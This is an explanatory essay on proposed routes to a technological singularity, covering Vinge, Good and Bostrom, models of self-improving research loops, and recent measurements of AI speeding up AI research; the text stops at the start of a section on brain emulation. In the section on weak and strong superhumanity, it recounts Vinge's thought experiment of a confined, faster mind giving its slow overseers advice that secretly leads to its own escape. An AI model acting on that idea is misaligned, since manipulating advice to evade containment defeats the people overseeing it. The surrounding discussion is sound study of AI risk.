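# Technological routes to a singularity and what each would mean for humanity

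## What a singularity is and which technologies have been proposed as its cause

A technological singularity is the creation, through technology, of intelligence greater than any human's, which then drives further progress. Most people who use the term today have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, but the writers who developed the idea also named other possible causes: brain implants, drugs or genes that improve the human intellect, computer copies of human brains, and networks in which people and machines together act as one mind. Each of these technologies, including AI, is a proposed route to a singularity. People disagree about whether any of them leads there, and about almost every question of how fast the change would come and what it would leave for humans to do.

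### From von Neumann to Vinge

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about how quickly technology was changing human life, a change that seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge pointed out in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann seems to have meant more of the ordinary kind of progress, and the remark does not mention thinking machines.

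The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine in a 1965 paper, defining it as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intellect far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He argued that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

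I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at building machines, so it could build a still better one, which could do the same. It doesn't follow that the improvements would come faster and faster, because each might be harder to find than the one before.

Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, gave the word its present meaning. He adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but dropped the requirement that a machine start it. He considered it essential that something smarter than humans exist and take over the work of making progress, writing that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. He based his expectation of a break with the past on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt roughly as fast as natural selection allows,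 while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. He thought a mind that ran the same experiments much faster would be as different from humans as humans are from other animals.

Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a talk to AI researchers, gives the same dates. As of December 2026, four years of that period remain.

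Vinge had already used the word in a 1983 magazine column, where he described "an intellectual transition as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. The black hole image is still in use. In February 2025 Elon Musk said humanity was on the event horizon of the singularity, and that June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which collects these remarks, interprets the event horizon as the arrival of a system that can improve itself without help, and Vinge's greater intelligences as AI.

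That definition is narrower than the one Vinge proposed ten years after the column. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise defines the singularity through AI systems that build better AI systems, but mentions brain emulation, biology, and networks and organisations as other paths to superintelligence. A definition that mentions only AI excludes those paths before anyone has examined them. Vinge's definition is more useful for comparing routes because it specifies what has to arrive without specifying how.

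### Speed, superintelligence and unpredictability

Even Vinge's version of the singularity combines several claims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom identified three distinct ones in his comments on Vinge's essay, which the economist Robin Hanson collected in 1998 along with those of other writers. The first, which Bostrom called Verticality, is that progress becomes so fast that its curve looks almost vertical. The second, Superintelligence, is that minds greater than human come into being. The third, Unpredictability, is that nobody before the event can know what will follow it.

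Progress could become very fast and superhuman minds could appear even if people had foreseen the result fairly well. Bostrom asked whether that would mean there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had mistaken its nature. He regarded this as a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not misunderstand each other.

In his replies to the commentators, Vinge described Verticality as "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He rejected the mathematical reading of "singularity", in which some quantity goes to infinity, and called that association the name's greatest weakness. He reduced his own position to the claims that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence and that progress after that would be harder to understand than any before it, in kind and not only in degree.

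The claim that a singularity is unpredictable drew the most criticism. Bostrom objected that if nothing can be known about what follows a singularity, nobody has a reason to steer towards a good outcome. Hanson argued that a mind with human powers of abstraction could understand higher minds at least in general terms, if slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this. Intuitively he still favoured the strong claim, but he increasingly found a milder picture plausible. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person, and only its "intuition" is extraordinary, because it sorts vast amounts of information unconsciously. In a later conference talk, Vinge (2005) explained the word more modestly, as a place where some regularity fails or the rules change, and where what comes next is less knowable than before.

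In the same talk, Vinge distinguished between a soft takeoff, a transition that lasts years and whose beginning and end people might dispute, and a hard takeoff, which might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He thought a very fast transition was likely but hoped for a slow one.

Other definitions require speed. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, follows earlier authors in requiring a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a discontinuity in human history that results from the acceleration. Superhuman minds that improved slowly after they arrived would meet Vinge's definition but not this one. The difference matters for the slower routes. Over a couple of centuries, a population of genetically enhanced people might come to outthink everyone now alive and direct all further research. That would be a singularity on Vinge's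 definition, though a slow one.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge's account of how a mind might exceed a human one came out of a dispute about containment. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could confine superhuman devices physically, or bind them with rules, and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, one day for the masters is about 2,700 years for the captive, who would have ample time to devise advice that helped the masters but also led to the captive's freedom.

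Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster than a human brain. He guessed that such a mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, which it would experience as tens of thousands of years. Strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand subjective years, would produce a single human insight, but he thought something different might happen if the mind were cleverly rewired first. He could not say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but he expected it to communicate at widely varying bandwidths, copy and merge parts of itself, and grow or shrink its self-awareness to suit the problem.

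Speed alone also has a practical drawback. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, noted that the outside world would seem a million times slower to a brain running a million times faster. The brain would struggle to interpret its senses, and a simple sped-up copy in an unaltered environment would not work. Research would face the same mismatch, since faster thinking does not shorten a chemical reaction or a clinical trial.

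Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) later distinguished three forms of superintelligence: speed superintelligence, which corresponds to Vinge's weak superhumanity; quality superintelligence, which is close to his strong kind; and collective superintelligence, in which many lesser minds together outperform any one of them. Bostrom held that any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the others. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) called this conclusion odd and named speed superintelligence as the doubtful case.

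Vinge's example of a sped-up dog gives some support to the doubt, though perhaps less than it appears to. A fast dog makes no progress on minds because dogs don't study them, whereas people do and have improved their tools for it within a few generations. Ten thousand subjective years of work by good researchers could plausibly produce a better design for a mind, at least if they could run the necessary experiments inside a computer. Weak superhumanity might therefore be a stage on the way to the strong kind, but that depends on how hard the design problem is, which can't be determined from the definitions.

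### The lists of routes

Vinge's 1993 essay names four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that wake up together with their users, computer interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Vinge noted that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. He published a new list in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, which Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduced, and revised it again in the 2010 talk. The table compares these lists with the paths in Bostrom's 2014 book.

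| What becomes superhuman | Vinge, 1993 | Vinge, 2008 | Vinge, 2010 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine | Superhumanly intelligent computers | Artificial intelligence | Artificial intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
| A computer copy of a brain | – | – | – | Whole brain emulation |
| A biologically improved person | Biological improvement of the intellect | Biomedical | – | Biological cognition |
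| A person together with a computer | Intimate computer/human interfaces | Intelligence amplification | Intelligence amplification | Brain–computer interfaces |
| A networked group | Large networks and their users | Internet | Computer networks plus humanity | Networks and organisations |
| Networked devices | – | Digital Gaia | Digital Gaia | – |

In 2008 Vinge added a route he called Digital Gaia, in which a world of embedded, networked processors works well enough to count as a superhuman being. He had remarked in passing in 1993 that if networking reached into ubiquitous embedded systems, it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". In 2010 he called the route clear-cut and credible. Humans are part of the mind in the Internet route, whereas the intelligence in Digital Gaia is that of the sensors, actuators and logic, even if some of the devices are embedded in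 people.

Biology had its own entry in 1993 and 2008 but not in 2010. In his 2005 talk, Vinge listed biological research and research on human–computer interfaces as the two ways to achieve intelligence amplification (IA), which means raising human intelligence through tools, interfaces or biology rather than building a separate mind. This suggests that biology was moved under IA. If so, the drop from five routes to four was partly a change in grouping. But it also reflected Vinge's judgement of biology. Under the IA heading in 2010, he wrote that, in this context, "biological life doesn't have legs".

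Bostrom's list also differs from Vinge's in giving a separate path to whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a model of it on a computer closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Vinge mentioned mind uploads in 2010 as one of the possibilities that enthusiasts had dwelt on, but he did not include them in his list. Bostrom counted only devices that connect with the brain itself as joining humans to computers, and he widened networks to include organisations, so that a better-run institution counts as a small step along the path. His book has no counterpart to Digital Gaia.

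Wearable cameras, phones and other personal devices that extend memory have no row of their own either. They belong under intelligence amplification in Vinge's scheme. In 1993 he recommended several projects, including an interface that would let people use computers and networks without having to sit at a machine, much as smartphones later did.

These lists are inventories of proposed routes, not evidence that any of them works, and their authors revised them as fashions in computing changed. In 1997, Bostrom had already taken the sensible approach of defining superintelligence without specifying how anyone would build it. Any thinking system would count if it was far better than the most capable people alive at every kind of mental work, from scientific creativity to wise judgement. His examples of what could qualify ranged from classical AI and quantum computers to brain tissue grown outside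 the skull and drug treatment of ordinary brains.

### Why nanotechnology is not on the lists

The table does not include molecular nanotechnology, which would use molecule-sized machinery to build objects atom by atom. But in the 1990s, several of the same writers expected it to transform the world about as thoroughly as superintelligence would. Its mature form would include an assembler that could make nearly anything.

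In a 1998 comment, Bostrom considered a world that had such assemblers but no superintelligence. He thought progress there would be very fast by ordinary standards, but people would still have to solve the huge problems of designing complex machines and medical instruments. He expected several years to pass before nanotechnology made most things, and he did not think the result would be a singularity. Vinge agreed and thought the tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off, into something like the "golden age" at the end of progress that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

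An assembler multiplies what people can make, but it doesn't help them think of new things to make. Good enough design software would remove that bottleneck, but software that could design anything without human help would itself be superhuman AI, and the AI would then be the cause of the singularity.

Nanotechnology could still contribute to a singularity by supplying hardware for the technologies that would actually cause it. Bostrom expected superhuman AI and nanotechnology each to lead fairly soon to the other. A superhuman AI could work out how to build assemblers. Assemblers could build computers powerful enough for superhuman AI, or structural replicas of the best human brains that ran several orders of magnitude faster, in which case the singularity would begin when such a replica started to think.

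### Gain, lag and ceiling

Good's argument did not settle whether a self-improving loop speeds up, and the same question applies to every technology in the table. The answer depends on three quantities. Gain is how many times a technology's output doubles when the effort to improve it doubles. Lag is the time one turn of the loop takes, such as the time to train a model or raise a child. Ceiling is how far the loop can run before physical or biological limits stop it.

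If A is the level of the technology and E is all the research effort that has gone into it so far, a gain of r means that each doubling of E doubles A r times, so A is proportional to E^r. For A to double, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.

Suppose the technology does the research, or speeds up the people who do it, so that research effort per year grows in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then doubles the yearly effort. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. Equivalently, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−1/r).

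With r = 1.2, the exponent is 1/6, so the growth rate rises by about 12% at each doubling and each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last. With r = 0.8, the exponent is −1/4, and each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last. These differences accumulate over successive doublings, as the following table shows for a technology whose first doubling takes one year.

| Gain (r) | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
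|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.35 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 years | 24.6 years |

When r is above 1, the shrinking intervals add up to a finite total. With r = 1.2 that total is about 9.2 years, by which time the formula gives infinitely many doublings. This is the mathematical singularity that Vinge said he did not mean, and lag and ceiling prevent it. The formula assumes that every improvement is used in research at once. If each turn of the loop takes some minimum time, a decade contains a limited number of turns, each adding a finite amount. In the example with r = 1.2, the thirteenth doubling would take three months. If training a new model also takes three months, the smooth curve is no longer a good approximation by then. A loop that runs through human generations is limited by this delay from the start, because at 25 years a turn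 it completes only four turns a century, however high its gain.

The assumption that effort grows in step with the technology is as open to doubt as any estimate of r, and published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1. An AI system that can do research by itself might satisfy the assumption, but a memory aid probably would not. If a memory aid has to become four times as good to double research effort, each doubling of its quality raises effort by a factor of only about 1.4, and each doubling takes less time than the last only if r is greater than 2.

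Gain can also fall as the loop runs. In 1998, Vinge considered a barrier of this kind the most likely obstacle to a singularity. He called it Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, and it holds that the best achievable effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. If a thousandfold improvement in hardware brought software to a certain level, it would take a millionfold improvement to double that level and a trillionfold improvement to quadruple it. Vinge offered the rule as an explanation that analysts in 2050 might give for why no singularity had happened, without claiming that it was true. He also listed symptoms to watch for, such as large software projects that kept failing.

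A singularity in Vinge's sense is still possible with a gain below 1. The technology in the bottom row of the table improves about a thousandfold in 25 years, though more slowly at each step. If its ceiling is above the human level, it can become superintelligent and then drive further progress without Verticality.

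## Artificial intelligence that improves artificial intelligence

AI researchers spend most of their time thinking, writing code and running experiments on computers, and AI systems can now do a good deal of this work. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, and part of it is already running. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, largely because its Claude models wrote it. Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and not their quality.

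One model helps design its successor, the company trains the successor, and the successor then takes over the research, so no program has to rewrite itself while it runs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore models the loop as a whole research system, including the AI models and the work of generating, evaluating, training and deploying the next ones. In the paper's model, an improvement speeds up research only after a delay, and further improvements get harder to find as capability rises.

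The loop would be complete if AI systems could formulate research questions, design and run experiments, and refine new AI systems without human help. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats this as a possible threshold for an intelligence explosion. AI might improve a great deal on existing chips through better software alone, so the time it takes to build better chips might not hold it back, as sceptics often argue it would.

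### Software, chip design and chip production

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish these possibilities in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They describe three feedback loops, which they expect to start one after another.

In the software loop, AI takes over the work of the technical staff at companies such as OpenAI. It improves training algorithms, generates training data and finds better ways to use trained models. The main delay is training a leading model, which takes about three months, although some improvements made after training take only days.

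The chip technology loop covers research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Manufacturers can sometimes start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, but ASML's improvements have no effect until someone builds the new machines and installs them in a factory. Chip research is also harder to automate than software research, because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice outside the AI companies and many experiments take place in the physical world.

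In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials, build the factories and run them. A new factory takes years to build, and robotics has been one of the slower parts of AI to advance.

The table gives Forethought's estimates for each loop. Effective compute is the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

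| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main lag | Chance that progress accelerates, alone | Chance together with the loops above | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Training a model: months | 50% | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | All research on computing hardware | Updating factories and printing chips: many months | 65% | 75% | 6 orders of magnitude |
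| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories | Building factories: years | 80% | 90% | 5 orders of magnitude |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough. The percentages apply only if AI has already automated the work in question, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower.

The odds improve down the table because the evidence on gain improves, so the loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to complete a cycle. Historically, each doubling of the resources going into hardware research has doubled the number of calculations a dollar buys about five times. That figure would be lower for research labour alone, and lower again near physical limits, but it would have to fall a long way to reach 1. The argument for chip production needs little data, because twice as many robots can build twice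 as many robots and factories. That is already a gain of 1, and any improvement in the robots themselves raises it. Scarce raw materials could lower it, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

A weak software loop could still contribute to an explosion. Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, chip quality and the number of chips, so doublings in each add up. If doubling the research effort everywhere gave 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 of chip quality, neither loop would accelerate alone, but together they would have a gain of 1.3. The combined chance for software and chip technology is only 75%, yet if the two estimates were independent, the chance that at least one loop was strong enough by itself would already be 82.5%. The lower number makes sense only if weakness in one loop makes weakness in the other more likely, which seems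 reasonable because the same AI researchers would work on both.

The estimates of room for growth are the least certain in the table. Forethought supposes that the first AI system to match top human experts takes 10^29 calculations to train, while a human brain uses about 10^24 to learn what an adult knows. That gap accounts for five of the software loop's twelve orders of magnitude, and the other seven are a guess about how much more efficiently than the brain software could learn. Chips might improve by two orders of magnitude with current technology and by six if they approached Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit. Production could grow by five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by another nine using the sun's whole output.

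If capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have recently, twelve orders of magnitude of software progress would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. Better chip technology would add about two more such jumps, and increased chip production would add between two and five.

Forethought finds several courses plausible. The feedback loops in software and chip design might be too weak to accelerate progress without robot-built factories, in which case the explosion would start at roughly the pace of 2020–2024 and take off much later. Software might instead improve by about three orders of magnitude, then stall until the chip feedback loops took effect. Or it might improve by six or more orders of magnitude within months and produce technology that shortened the delays in chipmaking, so that the later loops started before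 anyone noticed a slowdown. The slower courses involve far more companies and countries, which affects who ends up with power.

### How strong the software loop is

The 50% figure for software comes largely from Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 estimate that each doubling of cognitive research effort brings 1.2 doublings of software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Davidson and Houlden based their estimate on past gains in efficiency, which come from researchers finding algorithms that reach the same result with less computation. The research organisation Epoch AI had found that, across several areas of AI, efficiency doubled between 0.8 and 3.5 times for each doubling of research input. Davidson and Houlden adjusted these figures upward to include other kinds of software progress. They also adjusted them downward to count only cognitive effort, because past researchers had a growing supply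 of computers on which to test their ideas, and a software-only explosion would have to rely on the existing stock.

The range extends a factor of three either way, from 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling of software takes a year. At a gain of 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the one before, and the tenth takes more than 11,000 years. At 3.6, each takes 0.61 times as long as the one before, and the formula puts every later doubling within about two and a half years of the start. Spreading the probability evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale would put about 58% of it above 1, slightly more than Forethought's 50%.

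*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) starts from a standard model of innovation in which a fixed number of human researchers build on a growing stock of ideas. In this model, progress accelerates by itself only if a 1% increase in the stock raises the rate of discovery by more than 1%. Historical estimates for software and AI algorithms don't meet this condition unless further feedback loops are included.

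This is compatible with a gain of 1.2. With a fixed workforce and a gain of r, a 1% increase in the level of software changes the rate of discovery by (1 − 1/r)%, which is less than 1% for any positive r. If AI supplies the researchers, better software also increases research labour proportionally. This adds 1 percentage point, making the total change (2 − 1/r)%, or about 1.17% when r is 1.2. The case for acceleration therefore depends on AI replacing human labour, because AI that only helped human researchers would add less than 1 percentage point.

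Delays matter even when the gain is high. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord found that a mathematical singularity is harder to get than recent economic models suggest, because the delay on each turn has to fall rapidly towards zero. He also describes a neglected case between exponential growth and a singularity. If every turn took three months, and capability doubled on the first turn, quadrupled on the second and grew eightfold on the third, growth would be faster than exponential but capability would be finite on every date, though that might not reassure people living through it.

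### What METR found at Anthropic

Forethought's estimates concern a fully automated loop, which doesn't exist yet. The best evidence on the partly automated one comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI.

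METR had reason to want better evidence than companies usually provide. In May, it had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey about AI use (METR, 2026). The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR this time had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

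The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

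The estimate drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would probably make its own trend the better guide. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

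Developers have usually improved models by using more computation for training, but METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, while other factors probably had a larger role when the pace first picked up in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

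METR concluded that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic's researchers, however, described signs that this might change soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

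Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR said the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore follow the reasoning behind the 1.9 but have to take the 80% largely on trust. METR's independence makes the 80% easier to trust, but outsiders still can't fully check the argument for it.

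Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly made overall progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI was not yet speeding up research by that much. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two and an acknowledgement that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

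### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Capability depends on both training compute and software, but AI has sped up only the software, so software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra estimates that it must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which follows if training compute supplied between a third and a half of the earlier growth. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

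Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that output rises with the square root of each. Doubling output with the same computers would then take four times the labour.

She then allows for ideas getting harder to find. A year of fast progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more research labour. This brings her estimate to roughly ten times, though it is very uncertain. She compares the increase to giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day, rather than hiring ten times as many staff, who would get in each other's way.

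Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement with Cotra's result is striking, but METR's warning about surveys applies here too, and Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. If computing power contributed nothing, two to three times the labour would be enough at the start, but if it contributed two thirds of the total, the researchers would have to be 8 to 27 times as fast.

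Cotra's argument also gives some reason to doubt an explosion. Before AI helped much, companies kept progress steady by adding staff and computers every year to offset the growing difficulty of the work. Sustaining double that pace requires labour to grow faster than hiring allows, so AI has to contribute more each year just to keep the pace from falling. If the speed-up stayed at ten times, progress would slow again.

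The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario of a rapid takeoff, also reads METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, but extrapolates the other way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this is five months ahead of their scenario. All of them now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, 2027 will bring an AI researcher so good that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. That is a large change to base on a year of data from one company, although METR's staff saw more evidence than they could publish.

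### Time horizons and work that is hard to check

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, covers the whole industry. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and that the pace might have picked up towards the end. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. The measurements for the longest tasks are noisy. When METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The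 suite contained few very long tasks, and METR had to guess how long a human would take on many of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurement in November with tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

For a self-improvement loop, though, the kind of task may matter more than its length. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check success automatically, as in mathematics and programming. By contrast, it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement. One was designing new evaluations of AI, which is part of AI research and so directly relevant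 to the loop. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI got a similar result with its own office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's employees had done, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two of the six have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR used Anthropic's version of that index to measure the acceleration, so even if progress on the index doubles in speed, models' ability to do a job may not improve twice as fast.

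The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain the bottleneck even if models improve at individual tasks. He thinks companies can hand over any work they understand well enough to specify, while humans will do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. These teams ship somewhat faster, but it isn't clear that their users are much better off. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise accepts that AI is improving itself but expects friction to prevent a fast takeoff.

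If people keep a tenth of the work at their old speed, and the steps must be done in order, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. Keeping a hundredth would raise the limit to a hundred times. On this view, Cotra's tenfold speed-up is already near the point where the remaining human work matters most. Narayanan's prediction would fail if AI also learned to do the work between the tasks. He agrees that fully closing the loop would be a different situation, and he thinks regulators should focus on it.

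### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam made the most direct quantitative case against an explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He agrees that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But he calculates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away".

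A loop sustains itself when each improvement in AI produces enough extra research to bring the next equally large improvement just as quickly. This happens when the gain multiplied by the response of research effort to better AI equals 1. A response of 1 means that doubling the level of AI doubles the research effort. On a simple reading, Naam's claim implies a product of 0.1 to 0.2. If the gain were 1.2, doubling the level of AI would then increase research effort by only 6% to 12%. Forethought assumes a response of 1 because it considers a world in which AI does all the research. This difference explains some of their disagreement, but not all of it, since Naam doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away.

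Naam supports the calculation with several claims about AI progress. Some can be checked against METR's assessment, published six weeks later.

- **Acceleration.** Naam wrote that there was no sign of it. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic contradicts this, and even the 1.4 for all developers points the other way, though less firmly.
- **Resources.** Naam argued that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. This was true of the earlier period, but METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason for the recent change.
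- **Difficulty.** Naam holds that ideas get harder to find and that companies may need better AI merely to maintain the pace. METR's results don't conflict with this, and Cotra builds the same assumption into her own estimate.
- **Diminishing returns.** Naam sees sharp ones. METR found nothing that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Naam was therefore probably wrong about acceleration, at least at one company, but his main conclusion could still be right. As Forethought explains, automating research speeds up progress at first even if the loop is weak, and the pace then falls back as improvements get harder. A doubling over one year could be the start of an explosion or a boost that will fade. Telling them apart would require measuring how much each of several successive generations of models adds to research, and METR has published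 an estimate for only one year.

Naam's reply to METR shifted the argument towards what the benchmarks measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in late November 2026, he used data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own employees' use of AI to compare the length of real tasks that models completed 80% of the time with projections based on METR's time horizons. For the same models, the projections were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the best models available on 1 September, the projection was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

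AI with short horizons on everyday work could still have a large effect on research, because an engineer who can hand over a hundred small tasks a day may get a great deal done. But short horizons are evidence against AI soon running the whole research process by itself, which Forethought's software loop requires. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than projected.

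These data come from OpenAI and Google, while METR's acceleration figure comes mainly from Anthropic. Anthropic may be ahead, an objection Naam considers, or its benchmark scores may have risen faster than its models' usefulness in research. People outside the company can't yet tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic has not published figures on everyday use as detailed as OpenAI's and it redacted much of what METR saw.

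## Copying a human brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation would reproduce the brain of someone who is already a good researcher, so its makers wouldn't have to discover which designs and training methods produce one, as AI developers do. They would need to know in detail what the brain's cells do, though they might not need to understand how the brain reasons. Neuroscientists don't yet have such detailed knowledge of the brain cells of any animal.

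### From a living brain to a running model

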